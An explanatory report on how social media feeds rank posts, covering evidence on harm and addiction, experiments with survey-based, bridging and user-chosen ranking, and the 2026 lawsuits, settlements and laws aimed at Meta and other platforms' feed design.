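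Estimates of the effect on a whole population also depend heavily on which trial is used. Haidt and Rausch calculate that if young adults cut down on social media for two weeks, the number with clinical depression could fall by about a third. They start from a wellbeing scale with an average of 51 and a standard deviation of 7, on which a score below 41 suggests depression. If scores follow a bell curve, 7.7% of people score below 41. If everyone improves by 0.22 SD, that share drops to about 5.0%, a fall of 35%. The arithmetic is right and shows how a small average change can matter at the extremes. But with the 0.06 SD from the largest experiment, the fall would be only about 11%. Both figures also assume that people near the cutoff improve as much as everyone else.

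The two sides also want different standards of proof. Haidt and Rausch ask readers to decide whether harm is more likely than not, because they think wrongly keeping a 14-year-old off Instagram would do much less harm than wrongly calling the platform safe. Critics give more weight to what teenagers would lose. Techdirt, for example, argues that broad restrictions harm young people who rely on social media, including some with disabilities.

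### Is it addiction?

Psychologists also disagree about whether anyone can be addicted to social media. Techdirt's *The Social Media Addiction Verdicts Are Built On A Scientific Premise* (2026) quotes a newsletter in which Jacqueline Nesi, a clinical psychologist at Brown University, sets out both positions. Some researchers think the word fits because compulsive users lose control, have something like withdrawal symptoms and carry on despite the harm. Others reply that the evidence relies on people's own reports, that other researchers haven't replicated the findings, and that many heavy users cope well unless they already had other problems.

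The trials of short breaks offer some evidence that users experience withdrawal. People felt worse in the first few days, and Haidt and Rausch think irritability and cravings for the apps were the cause. But people who aren't addicted might also feel worse after losing touch with their friends.

Nesi thinks "addiction" may be the right word for a small number of people whose social media use seriously disrupts their lives and who can't stop, but not for the vast majority of users. She also argues that applying the word to everyone makes it harder to hold companies responsible, because it shifts attention from how they design their apps to what is wrong with each user.

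According to Haidt and Rausch, Facebook found that 12.5% of its users had compulsive habits that affected their sleep, work, parenting or relationships. If that share applied to the 231 million Americans who used Facebook each month in 2020, about 29 million of them would have had such habits, though many might not meet a clinical definition of addiction.

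## Ranking for something other than engagement

Large platforms already add other terms to the engagement score when they rank posts. Jonathan Stray, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, said in *Ranking Content On Signals Other Than User Engagement* (Hendrix, 2024) that no platform had ranked by engagement alone since about 2015. Researchers have tested bigger changes by altering people's feeds from outside the companies.

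### Predicting survey answers

To rank posts by what users say about them, a platform asks a random sample of users about a post they have just seen. It trains a model to predict the answers, using the same technology that predicts clicks, and adds the prediction to every post's score. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* reports that five of the seven platforms at its workshop were already using such surveys. At one of them, the predictions correlated only weakly (about 0.2) with people's real answers.

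Surveys can reveal preferences that likes don't. Meta has found that people sometimes like a post and then ask to see fewer posts like it.

Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes a survey in which viewers rate how well a video matches their interests. When Meta's older rules marked a video as a true interest, viewers agreed 48% of the time. A model trained on survey answers raised this to 63%. In a test on more than 10 million users, adding the model to the ranking increased high ratings by 5.4%, cut low ratings by 6.8% and raised total engagement by 5.2%.

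The choice of survey question affects how well a platform can predict whether users will return. In *Retentive Relevance*, Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), who all work at Meta, compared three questions on a large video platform. They asked users in 18 countries whether a video matched their interests, whether it was worth their time, or how likely they were to return to the platform for more posts like it. Without any survey answer, a model predicted with 78% accuracy whether someone would return the next day. Adding the answer about returning raised this to 83%, but the other two made no significant difference.

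The researchers then built the predicted answer into the ranking. If p is the probability that a user would say they were likely to return:

new score = old score + a, if p is above 0.76

new score = old score − b × (0.38 − p), if p is below 0.38

The score stays the same between those limits. The company chooses a and b, so suppose it sets a to 0.05 and b to 0.5. A prank video scores 0.60, but its p is only 0.20, so its new score is 0.60 − 0.5 × 0.18 = 0.51. A pottery lesson scores 0.50 and has a p of 0.80, so it rises to 0.55 and ranks above the prank.

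In a two-week test, this change raised the number of sessions per user by 0.03%, give or take 0.026. Users reported 1.4% less content and pressed "not interested" 2.6% less often. The fall in complaints suggests users were better off. But the question asks people how likely they are to use the app, which is what the company wants them to do, and someone who feels hooked could truthfully answer "very likely" about videos they regret watching. Asking whether a video was worth their time comes closer to measuring users' own benefit, but given these results, a company that wants people back tomorrow has little reason to use that question.

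### What platform staff have disclosed about long-term use

Companies would have more reason to use other signals if doing so kept people on the platform longer. Cunningham (2023) argues in *Ranking by Engagement* that managers care most about long-run retention and would give up a lot of engagement to get it.

Dropping engagement from the ranking altogether appears to make people use a platform less. Twitter kept a group of users on a chronological feed from 2016, and they saw about 38% fewer posts a day than other users. According to the workshop paper, adding measures of quality is more promising. These are scores that don't depend on who is looking, such as how likely a post is to be clickbait.

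Facebook tested the effect of its quality scores by removing many of them from the feeds of a random group of users. After a month, these users saw about 0.4% more posts, but after two years they were less active than other users. YouTube saw a similar reversal when it lowered the ranking of videos it considered trashy or tabloid-style. Watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but after three months it had recovered and grown.

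A typical launch test of one or two weeks would have missed both reversals. Ravi Iyer, a former Meta employee who worked on the paper with Stray, told Hendrix that it is hard to persuade someone to accept worse figures now for a benefit in two years.

These examples come mostly from leaked documents and the companies' own accounts. Stray said that the group paid special attention to cases where doing the right thing was good for business, so such cases may look more common here than they are. The paper found no clear public evidence that ranking by surveys improves retention. Bakhshi and colleagues have since provided some, though the gain was tiny and the test short.

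Facebook has also switched off parts of its ranking formula for certain subjects. In 2021 it stopped using predicted comments and shares to rank political posts. Two other platforms at the workshop said they used modified ranking for political and health content.

### Posts that both sides value

Bridging-based ranking favours posts that people on opposing sides both value. For example, it would rank a post liked by 30% of left-wing users and 30% of right-wing users above one liked by 70% of left-wing users and 5% of right-wing users.

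| Way of scoring | 30% and 30% | 70% and 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the two sides | 30 | 37.5 |
| Left-wing users only | 30 | 70 |
| Lower of the two sides | 30 | 5 |

If the audience is evenly split, a platform that ranks by likes will put the second post higher, and a personalised feed will rank it even higher for left-wing users. A bridging algorithm can instead score each post by its approval among the side that likes it less, which puts the first post well ahead.

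To do this with real likes, a platform has to work out which side each user is on and show the post to enough people on both. It also has to decide where to apply the rule. A puppy photo that 60% of each side likes would beat both of these posts, so applying bridging to the whole feed could crowd out political posts. An accurate report that embarrasses one party could also score badly.

In 2020, Facebook found that comments which appealed to a politically diverse audience were of much higher quality than those which appealed to one side. Twitter's Birdwatch, now called Community Notes, also used appeal across political divides to choose which user-written corrections to show under a post. The corrections chosen this way were more helpful to readers and more accurate.

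### The Prosocial Ranking Challenge

In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray and colleagues gave 9,386 people a browser extension that could change their feeds on Facebook, X and Reddit for about six months around the 2024 US presidential election. They randomly assigned each person to a control group or to one of five ranking algorithms. Expert judges had picked three of the algorithms in a competition, and the researchers chose the other two.

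*Uprank Bridging* moved posts and comments up if software detected qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning. *Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic* did the same but also moved insults and moral outrage down. *Diverse Approval* replaced political posts with ones that a language model predicted both average Republicans and average Democrats would find valuable, and scored each post by the lower of the two ratings. *Challenging Stereotypes* replaced the most political fifth of the feed, often with surprising posts, such as one about Texas producing more solar power than California. *Add News* inserted posts from 95 reliable outlets with varied politics. These posts covered subjects the user already followed and made up at most 15% of the feed.

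Across all five rankers, affective polarisation fell by 0.027 SD (95% confidence interval roughly 0.003 to 0.05). The gap between people's feelings about the two parties narrowed by about 1.5 degrees on the 100-degree scale, which Stray and colleagues compare with two and a half years of the usual growth in polarisation. However, the figure in degrees wasn't statistically significant, because its margin of error just includes zero. About half of the change seems to have come from people feeling cooler towards their own party.

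People also became slightly more trusting of others in general. Their wellbeing, knowledge of the news, empathy for the other party and support for partisan violence didn't change significantly. They reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms (0.038 SD), measured by an index that includes meaningful connections, learning something useful and seeing posts that are bad for the world.

The table shows the results for each ranker. The last three columns give the change in minutes a day on a desktop computer.

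| Ranker | Polarisation (SD) | Experiences (SD) | Facebook | X | Reddit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Uprank Bridging* | −0.015 | −0.025 | −0.30 | +0.15 | −0.19 |
| *Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic* | −0.042 | −0.016 | −0.37 | +0.48 | −0.22 |
| *Diverse Approval* | −0.011 | −0.010 | +0.06 | −0.51 | +0.01 |
| *Challenging Stereotypes* | −0.020 | −0.064 | −0.46 | +0.36 | −0.14 |
| *Add News* | −0.044 | −0.068 | −0.38 | +0.19 | −0.04 |

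Only *Add News* and *Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic* significantly reduced polarisation. The estimated effects of the other three rankers were also reductions, and the experiment was too small to tell the rankers apart, so this doesn't prove that those two are better. The fall in good experiences came mainly from *Add News* and *Challenging Stereotypes*, which added posts from accounts people didn't follow.

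*Diverse Approval* came closest to the rule in the two-post example, and it had the smallest estimated effect on polarisation. But it relied on a language model to predict what each party would value, and the researchers hadn't systematically checked its output. Real votes from both sides might work better than these predictions.

In the study, people overall spent 0.37 fewer minutes a day on Facebook, 0.20 fewer on Reddit and 0.32 more on X. These changes are small, but people averaged only about 5.5, 1.8 and 3 minutes a day on the three sites, so they amount to roughly 7% to 11%. Although time on X rose overall, *Diverse Approval* cut it by half a minute.

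The overall figures may also leave out three of the five rankers, because they are almost identical to the paper's separate figures for the two *Uprank Bridging* rankers combined. A simple average of all five gives −0.29 minutes for Facebook, −0.12 for Reddit and +0.13 for X. These changes are in the same direction as the overall figures, but the gain on X is less than half as large.

On X, *Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic* reduced polarisation and increased use without clearly making people's experiences worse, which contradicts the idea that platforms have already found the feed that keeps people longest. But it reduced use of Facebook, so Meta would have less reason to adopt it. It also left wellbeing unchanged, whereas anxiety and depression rose in the experiment that hid toxic posts entirely. That fits the suggestion that moving toxic posts down is safer than removing them, although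 the two studies used different questions about mental health.

Only 3,739 people answered the final survey, though dropout rates didn't differ between rankers. The participants leaned Democratic and had to use social media on a computer. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge's *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement* argues that the effects would be larger if a platform adopted these algorithms, because the algorithms would also reach phones and might lead politicians and journalists to adapt their posts. That is plausible, but the experiment couldn't test it. Some of the team are now building similar feeds that Bluesky users will be able to choose.

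### Ranking by values the user chooses

Bridging applies one idea of a good post to everybody, whereas *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (Jahanbakhsh, Robertson and colleagues, 2026) describes a feed that ranks posts by the values each user chooses. Users choose from a list of 19 basic values from psychology, including caring, achievement and dominance. A language model rates how strongly each post expresses each value, and the system combines those ratings into a score using weights the user sets.

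Suppose a user gives caring a weight of 2 and dominance a weight of −1. If a post about neighbours mending a roof scores 0.9 for caring and 0 for dominance, its ranking score is 2 × 0.9 = 1.8. If a post in which someone gloats over a beaten rival scores 0 for caring and 0.8 for dominance, its ranking score is −1 × 0.8 = −0.8. The formula works like X's, except that the user sets the weights and the system doesn't need to predict what they will click on.

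In two experiments, with 141 and 250 participants, the researchers reordered people's own X feeds in this way and asked them to identify the reordered version. People could tell the two feeds apart, but found it harder when they had adjusted several values at once. The new order was almost unrelated to X's. Across 188 feeds, about 53% of pairs of posts were in the same order in both versions, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

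People can recognise their own values in a feed. It is harder to tell whether they would keep using it, because someone may admire posts about caring and still get bored of them.

### Feeds that users build for themselves

Language models also let people describe the feed they want in ordinary words. In *BONSAI*, El Malki, Monroy-Hernández and colleagues (2026) built a tool that turns such a description into a Bluesky feed. It suggests where to look for posts, scores them against what the user asked for, and sorts them by the user's preferred mix of relevance, recency and popularity. The 15 people who tried it over several weeks found new things to read and filtered out irrelevant or toxic posts, but they found it more work than they were used to.

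In *Compass*, Barua, Wang and Zhang (2026) tried to reduce that work on YouTube Shorts with a browser extension that tracks what people do and suggests preferences as they scroll. If someone watches several video game clips and then dislikes one, the extension offers to show fewer. It then adds and removes videos, and imitates the user's behaviour so that YouTube's own algorithm learns the new preference.

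In a ten-day test with 15 people, some had the full system and others had to remember to state their preferences and update the feed themselves. People with the full system refined their preferences 11.5 times on average, compared with 0.14 times in the other group. About 49% of the videos in their feeds were ones they wanted to see, compared with 20% in the other group's feeds. These percentages are rough because the test was so small, but the difference in how often people refined their preferences is striking. Even volunteers for a study of feed controls hardly used them unless the software prompted them.

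According to WIRED, researchers worked with Meta employees for two years on a longer experiment, in which a version of the Facebook feed responds to volunteers' feedback over several months. The experiment could show whether people's requests change as they use the resulting feed, but no findings seem to be public yet.

### The controls on offer in 2026, and who uses them

Instagram's *Introducing a new way to see and control your algorithm* announced in June 2026 that a tool called Your Algorithm now covered the whole app. It shows users an AI-written summary of the topics that influence their recommendations and lets them ask for more or less of each. Engadget's *Instagram wants you to personalize your Reels algorithm for 2026* points out that they can't use it to ask for fewer adverts. Meta's *User Control* also lists a Friends tab on Facebook and Instagram, and custom feeds on Threads.

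YouTube and X rely more on buttons such as "not interested", and X has also let people switch to a chronological feed. Bluesky gives users the most control, letting them subscribe to feeds other people have built or make their own with outside tools such as Skyfeed and Graze.

Public figures suggest that few people use such controls, though the figures mostly predate the newest tools. Stray told Hendrix that only 1% or 2% of users use them. A 2022 study of Twitter estimated that between 1% and 10% of users had opted out of the ranked feed. Barua and colleagues report that only a small fraction of users build a custom feed, even on platforms that allow it. Social Media Today doubted that people would use Instagram's new tool.

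Platforms can increase the use of their controls, and one at the workshop had done so by as much as ten times. Platforms had tried methods such as prompting people and putting a control on every post. Even rare feedback can improve the feed for everyone. Facebook trained a model on signs of dislike, such as people pressing the small X in the corner of a post, and used it in ranking. Users' ratings of whether posts were worth their time then rose by 3.3%, and they saw 8–10% less viral inflammatory content. However, people may press such buttons to bury their opponents' posts.

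### Does asking people remove the flattery?

Whether a different ranking makes a feed less agreeable depends on what the feed caters to. Meta's survey asks viewers how well a video matches their interests, so ranking by the answers should make a feed fit their tastes more closely. A runner who rates race footage highly will get more of it. Asking her is more honest than guessing from how long she watches, but the resulting feed is no less agreeable.

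Ranking posts by what users say they want can still flatter them politically. When Milli and colleagues rebuilt Twitter feeds this way, attacks on the users' opponents stayed in. A custom feed could flatter users even more. *Social Media Feed Elicitation* (2026) counts it as an advantage that people can block whatever they don't want, however unusual their preferences, but this also lets them block every argument against their own views.

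Such a feed would at least answer two of Eli Pariser's complaints about the filter bubble, that people can't see it and never chose it. Asking people what they want can also help with habits they regret, even if they would make the same choice about politics as the algorithm did. Someone who keeps watching video game clips and wishes they didn't can say so.

Companies could ask less self-centred questions. Workshop participants often got quite different answers when they asked whether people liked a post than when they asked whether it was good for the world. A platform could also ask whether a post treats the other side fairly. But somebody has to choose the question, and according to the paper, a company can try wordings until it finds an innocuous one that justifies a change it already wanted.

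Bridging reduces political flattery more directly because it doesn't depend on what each user asks for. But it may worsen people's experience, as two of the rankers that added unfamiliar posts did in the Challenge. The ranker that only reordered existing posts, moving kinder ones up and insults down, didn't clearly do so. It kept the friends and subjects people had chosen and mainly changed the tone of what they saw first.

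## How courts and legislators try to change the incentives

Companies that could rank posts differently often have little commercial reason to do so. Courts and legislators can give them one by banning harmful designs or making them expensive. In 2026 Meta lost two jury trials in the United States and agreed to pay most American states about $18 billion. The resulting orders limit when and for how long teenagers can use its apps but barely affect how it ranks posts.

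### Suing over the design instead of the posts

American law makes it hard to sue a platform over what its users post, so young people, school districts and states have sued over how the companies designed their apps.

Individuals who sue mostly rely on product liability, which treats an app much like a car or a power tool. A manufacturer can owe damages if a dangerous design injures someone. In a feed, the alleged defects are features such as infinite scroll, autoplay, notifications and recommendations that maximise engagement. The plaintiff has to prove that these features, and not only troubles at home or school, contributed to the injury.

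Governments can also use the law of public nuisance, which covers activities that harm a whole community, such as a sewage plant that contaminates the local groundwater. A state has to show that the defendant unreasonably interfered with something the public shares, but it doesn't have to trace each person's injury. If it succeeds, it can ask the court to make the defendant stop the harm and pay to clean it up.

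### Two defences

Section 230, part of a 1996 federal law, bars courts from treating a platform as the publisher or speaker of what its users post. Courts therefore ask whether the duty a company allegedly broke comes from its role as a publisher. If a man sues Facebook for leaving up a lie about him, he will normally lose, because he is complaining about what it published. But in 2021 a federal appeals court let a lawsuit proceed which alleged that Snapchat's "Speed Filter", together with the app's system of rewards, had encouraged dangerous behaviour. The court allowed it because the claim was about how Snapchat had designed its own product.

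Feeds are harder to judge because they consist of other people's posts. In 2024 a federal appeals court considered the case of a ten-year-old girl who died after TikTok's algorithm showed her a "Blackout Challenge" video. The court held that the recommendation was TikTok's own expression, so Section 230 didn't cover it. In 2025 Nevada's supreme court used different reasoning to allow a claim that TikTok had designed its app to keep children on it for as long as possible. It said the claim concerned TikTok's duty to provide a reasonably safe app.

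That second argument helps plaintiffs get past Section 230 but strengthens the other defence, the First Amendment, which protects speech from government interference. If recommendations are TikTok's own expression, a law or court order that changes them may restrict its speech. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the US Supreme Court said that platforms engage in expression when they select and arrange other people's posts according to their own standards, as newspaper editors do. But it did not decide whether the same is true of feeds whose algorithms "respond solely to how users act online". Engagement-based ranking comes close to that description, but platforms also remove and demote posts under their own rules.

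### The Los Angeles verdict

In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found that Meta and YouTube had harmed a young woman by designing their services to be addictive. It awarded $6 million in total, according to Techdirt's *Everyone Cheering The Social Media Addiction Verdicts Against Meta* (2026). The trial judge had ruled that Section 230 didn't apply because the claims were about "product design and other non-speech issues". MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict* (2026) reports that a judge refused to overturn the verdict in June.

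Damages don't force a company to redesign anything, and $6 million is trivial to Meta. The verdict matters more because there are so many similar claims. EPIC's *Meta Reaches $18 Billion Settlement with States over Youth Social Media Harms* (2026) reports that thousands of lawsuits by individuals and school districts continue. If a thousand plaintiffs each won $6 million, the total would be $6 billion, though many would probably lose or settle for less. Another trial, of Meta and Snap, began in October 2026.

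### New Mexico's polluting factory

The day before the Los Angeles verdict, a New Mexico jury found against Meta in a case about what the company told the public. The jury had to estimate how many people under 18 in the state had used Meta's platforms because they weren't properly informed of the risks. It settled on 75,000 violations and imposed the maximum penalty of $5,000 for each, or $375 million. The state had asked for $2 billion, according to Reason's *A Jury Hit Meta With a $375 Million Verdict* (2026).

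A judge in New Mexico's First Judicial District Court then ruled, without a jury, that Meta had also created a public nuisance. Meta's lawyers had compared the company to a polluting factory, which a court can order to stop polluting but shouldn't demolish, and the judge accepted the comparison. In the court's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026), the platforms are the factory, posts and adverts are its products, and psychological harm and the sexual exploitation of children are the pollution. The judge considered the harm public because it also burdens schools, hospitals and the police.

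The judge accepted an expert's estimate that one in ten New Mexico children aged 11 to 17 has a mental health problem they wouldn't have had without social media. That is a much stronger conclusion than the wellbeing experiments justify. The expert based the estimate on a state survey, adjusted for other possible causes, and on medical research. Meta's experts said the studies didn't definitively establish causation, but the judge found these experts' approach too restrictive. Meta also didn't have to be the only cause or even the main one, as long as it contributed substantially.

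The judge ordered Meta to pay $567 million into a fund, including $420 million for treatment. The state had proposed a fifteen-year programme, but the judge allowed five years and reduced the sum further because other companies share the blame. Meta must also stop most notifications to under-18s at night and during school hours, hide like counts from them unless a parent agrees, and limit them to 90 hours a month across Facebook and Instagram.

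These measures would apply only to children in New Mexico, and Meta has said it will appeal, according to PBS News' *A New Mexico judge ordered new child safeguards for Meta*.

### Why the judge left the algorithm alone

According to PBS News' *Jury finds Meta's platforms are harmful to children*, the state's lawyer Linda Singer had argued that Meta chose to aim its algorithms at "engagement and time spent for kids". The judge agreed that recommendations could create harmful feedback loops and contribute to addictive use. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan testified that Meta could ask users more often what they value, measure that value over longer periods, or rank posts partly by educational goals.

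The judge cited this testimony but granted "no abatement relief relative to the design and implementation of Meta's algorithms". He found the state's requests "vague and aspirational" and said they would interfere too much with Meta's business. He also said they would change how Meta displays posts, which would probably violate both the First Amendment and Section 230.

The judge refused to restrict autoplay and infinite scroll, partly on similar grounds and partly because Meta's competitors use them. Only Meta was in court, so a ban could have damaged it without changing the rest of the industry. The judge said features used across the industry were a matter for legislators or the executive.

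Section 230 therefore didn't prevent the judge from holding Meta liable for its design, but it helped prevent an order to change the ranking. Meta has to pay towards treating harm that its recommendations help cause, but can keep recommending posts in the same way. The state could have made a more precise request that a court could check, such as that Meta give users' survey answers a minimum weight in teenagers' feeds. But that would have answered only one of the objections, because it would still have changed which posts teenagers saw.

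One order bars Meta from recommending an under-18's account to any adult who isn't already connected to the minor. This limits which accounts Meta suggests, but not how it ranks posts.

New Mexico's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, has called Section 230 antiquated, according to News From The States. Changing it would require an act of Congress and wouldn't remove the First Amendment problem.

### What Meta agreed to change

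Dozens of other states had sued Meta together in federal court in Oakland, California. The trial began on 18 August 2026, and the two sides settled eight days later. Meta will pay up to $17.1 billion to 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories, and over $1 billion to Texas under a separate agreement, according to JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026). New Mexico and Florida did not join the settlement.

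The table lists the changes in the main settlement, as described in *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026).

| Change | Does it affect ranking? |
|---|---|
| Two-hour daily limit for under-18s, which only a parent can lift | No |
| Block on use from midnight to 6am, which only a parent can lift | No |
| No notifications by default from 10pm to 7am or during school hours | No |
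| Like and reaction counts hidden from under-18s | No, Meta can still use likes to rank posts |
| No cosmetic-surgery filters for under-18s | No |
| Option of a non-personalised feed for under-18s | Yes, for those who choose it |
| Existing safety measures for teenagers' content kept and improved | Possibly, if Meta hides or demotes more posts |
| Replies to 90% of teenagers' reports of harmful content within six hours | No |
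| More tools for parents | No |
| Better detection of users under 18 and removal of those under 13 | No |
| Independent auditor with wide access to information | No |
| No misleading statements about safety | No |

Meta has six months from the settlement to make the product changes, according to PPC Land, so some may not appear until late February 2027.

The non-personalised feed is the only measure that clearly changes ranking, and teenagers have to ask for it. Few people change such settings, as Instagram found when it offered the option to hide like counts. Making the feed the default would probably have had a much larger effect, since switching to a chronological feed reduced the time people spent on Facebook.

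Once a teenager has used up the two-hour daily limit, Meta gains nothing more that day from making the feed more absorbing. But it still gains from filling those two hours, and according to Meta's milestones, people use Instagram for under an hour a day on average. For most teenagers, Meta therefore has as much reason as before to rank posts by engagement.

The settlement also partly addresses the New Mexico judge's concern about competitors. If other platforms accept similar terms, the daily limit falls to one hour and the night-time block expands to 10pm–7am.

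Gioino (2026) reports in *Meta's $18 billion settlement leaves out the child protections* that, according to Torrez, the settlement omits protections New Mexico won at trial. The settlement's time limit is lower, at two hours a day compared with about three under New Mexico's limit of 90 hours a month, but the New Mexico judge's order doesn't let parents lift the limit.

### How large are the payments?

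The Georgia attorney general's office called Meta's agreement with US states over teen social media addiction the largest state consumer protection settlement outside the tobacco cases of the 1990s (*Carr Announces Largest Big Tech Settlement in History*, 2026). Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, called it "peanuts" (Canadian Lawyer, *Meta settles teen social media addiction suit with US states*, 2026).

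Meta brought in about $700 million a day in the third quarter of 2026. The table shows how long Meta would take to bring in each sum at that rate. The Los Angeles figure includes YouTube's share of the damages.

| Payment | Amount | Time to earn it in revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles verdict | $6 million | 12 minutes |
| New Mexico penalty | $375 million | 13 hours |
| New Mexico fund | $567 million | 19 hours |
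| Settlements with 48 states | $18 billion | 26 days |

Meta took a $9.89 billion charge for the settlement that quarter, according to Veiga (2026), in *Meta Q3 revenue tops estimates*. The charge was about 43% of what Meta's operating profit would otherwise have been.

The sum also looks larger beside what Meta earns from teenagers, though "peanuts" is fair as a share of the whole business. Spread evenly over ten years, $18 billion would be $1.8 billion a year, or 0.9% of Meta's 2025 revenue of $201 billion. Zuckerberg testified that teenagers bring in less than 1% of Meta's advertising revenue. If so, they bring in under about $2 billion a year, and Meta would be paying the states at least about nine-tenths of what it earns from showing teenagers adverts.

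New Mexico will have done better financially by going to trial if its awards survive the appeal. The two awards total $942 million, or about $450 for each of the state's 2.1 million residents. California will receive at most $2.1 billion, or about $54 for each of its 39 million residents.

However, a payment for past conduct doesn't affect what Meta gains from its next ranking change. If a test shows that a new algorithm increases sessions, the company has the same reason to launch it as before, unless it expects new lawsuits as a result. Expecting lawsuits might make managers more careful with teenagers' feeds, but it might also make them less willing to study harm, since plaintiffs have used companies' internal research against them.

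### Does liability for design become liability for speech?

In the Techdirt article, Mike Masnick asks readers to imagine an Instagram that shows only videos of paint drying, with the same infinite scroll, autoplay and recommendations. He argues that nobody would get hooked, so the harm must come from the posts. He quotes the law professor Eric Goldman, who thinks the line between design and publishing "seems illusory" because a social media service consists of other people's posts and decisions about how to present them.

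If they are right, lawyers can avoid Section 230 by describing a complaint about posts as a complaint about design. Masnick expects lawyers to use this tactic against small sites as well as Meta. Every forum has to put its posts in some order, and even newest-first is a choice that someone could blame for harm.

The paint example shows that a feed needs interesting posts to be harmful, but it doesn't show that the feed's design contributes nothing to the harm. Suppose two apps carry identical posts, but only one sends notifications at 3am. If that app's users sleep worse, the notifications caused the difference.

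Ranking is harder to separate from speech, because a plaintiff who calls a ranking harmful usually has to say which posts it promoted too much. A jury that blames Instagram for showing a girl hundreds of dieting videos is also judging the videos. The criticism is therefore much stronger for ranking than for notifications. The New Mexico judge made a similar distinction, restricting notifications and like counts because they were the features "least connected with platform content".

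A law might avoid part of this problem by regulating ranking without mentioning any subject or opinion. For example, it could limit how much weight a platform gives to predicted viewing time. Companies could still argue that choosing what to reward is an editorial decision.

### Laws aimed at feeds

Legislators can regulate every platform at once, so they don't face the New Mexico judge's problem of restricting only one competitor. In 2024, California and New York passed laws restricting "addictive feeds" for minors. The laws define these broadly as feeds that select or order posts using information about the user. Platforms need a parent's consent to show such a feed to a child. Without consent, they can still show posts from accounts the child follows, in date order. These laws go further than the settlement because they make the less personalised feed the default.

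The trade association NetChoice, whose members include Meta and Google, challenged California's law. In September 2025 a federal appeals court mostly declined to block it. The court said that whether a personalised feed is expressive depends on how the particular algorithm works, so NetChoice couldn't show that the restriction was unconstitutional in general. But the court blocked a rule that would have hidden like counts by default, because it considered this a restriction on speech. The New Mexico judge later treated like counts as one of the safest features to regulate, so courts don't yet agree on which features count as design and which count as speech.

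California's restriction initially covers users whom a platform knows to be minors. A broader duty to check ages is scheduled to begin on 1 January 2027. New York's law takes effect 180 days after the state's attorney general issues final rules. The attorney general's office published draft rules in September 2025.

The European Union has gone furthest in challenging how feeds rank content. Its Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to assess and reduce the risks their systems create, with fines of up to 6% of worldwide annual turnover. In February 2026 the European Commission, which enforces the act, preliminarily found that TikTok's design was addictive and broke the act. It objected to infinite scroll, autoplay, notifications and highly personalised recommendations, and said TikTok might need to change its recommender system and introduce effective breaks for users. TikTok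 rejected the findings, which bind it only if the Commission confirms them in a final decision.

A fine of 6% of Meta's 2025 revenue would be about $12 billion, less than the American settlement. But the Commission can also impose daily penalties until a company complies, which would affect its incentives more directly than a single payment.

The Commission has also been preparing a Digital Fairness Act, which would update consumer law to deal with addictive design and manipulative interfaces. In its work programme, the Commission scheduled the proposal for the last quarter of 2026. The European Parliament and national governments would then have to agree on a text, so the act is unlikely to change feeds for some time.

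### What the law offers adults

Nearly all the American measures protect only people under 18. The New Mexico order requires Meta to show adults a monthly banner linking to safety information, but an adult in California or New York can still receive a feed ranked entirely by engagement.

The European Union's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to offer at least one version of their recommendations that doesn't rely on profiling the user. In October 2025 an Amsterdam court ordered Meta to preserve Dutch users' choice of such a feed, because its apps kept switching them back. Users still have to find the option and want to use it.

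None of these laws treats agreeable content as a harm. Legislators can define a bedtime or a minimum age much more easily than the right amount of disagreement in someone's feed. In the United States, a law requiring feeds to show adults more opposing views would probably also fail in court. Texas and Florida passed laws restricting how platforms could moderate posts, partly because politicians thought the companies were biased against conservatives. In *Moody v. NetChoice*, which concerned those laws, the Supreme Court's majority said that a state can't interfere with private speech to promote its own idea of ideological balance.
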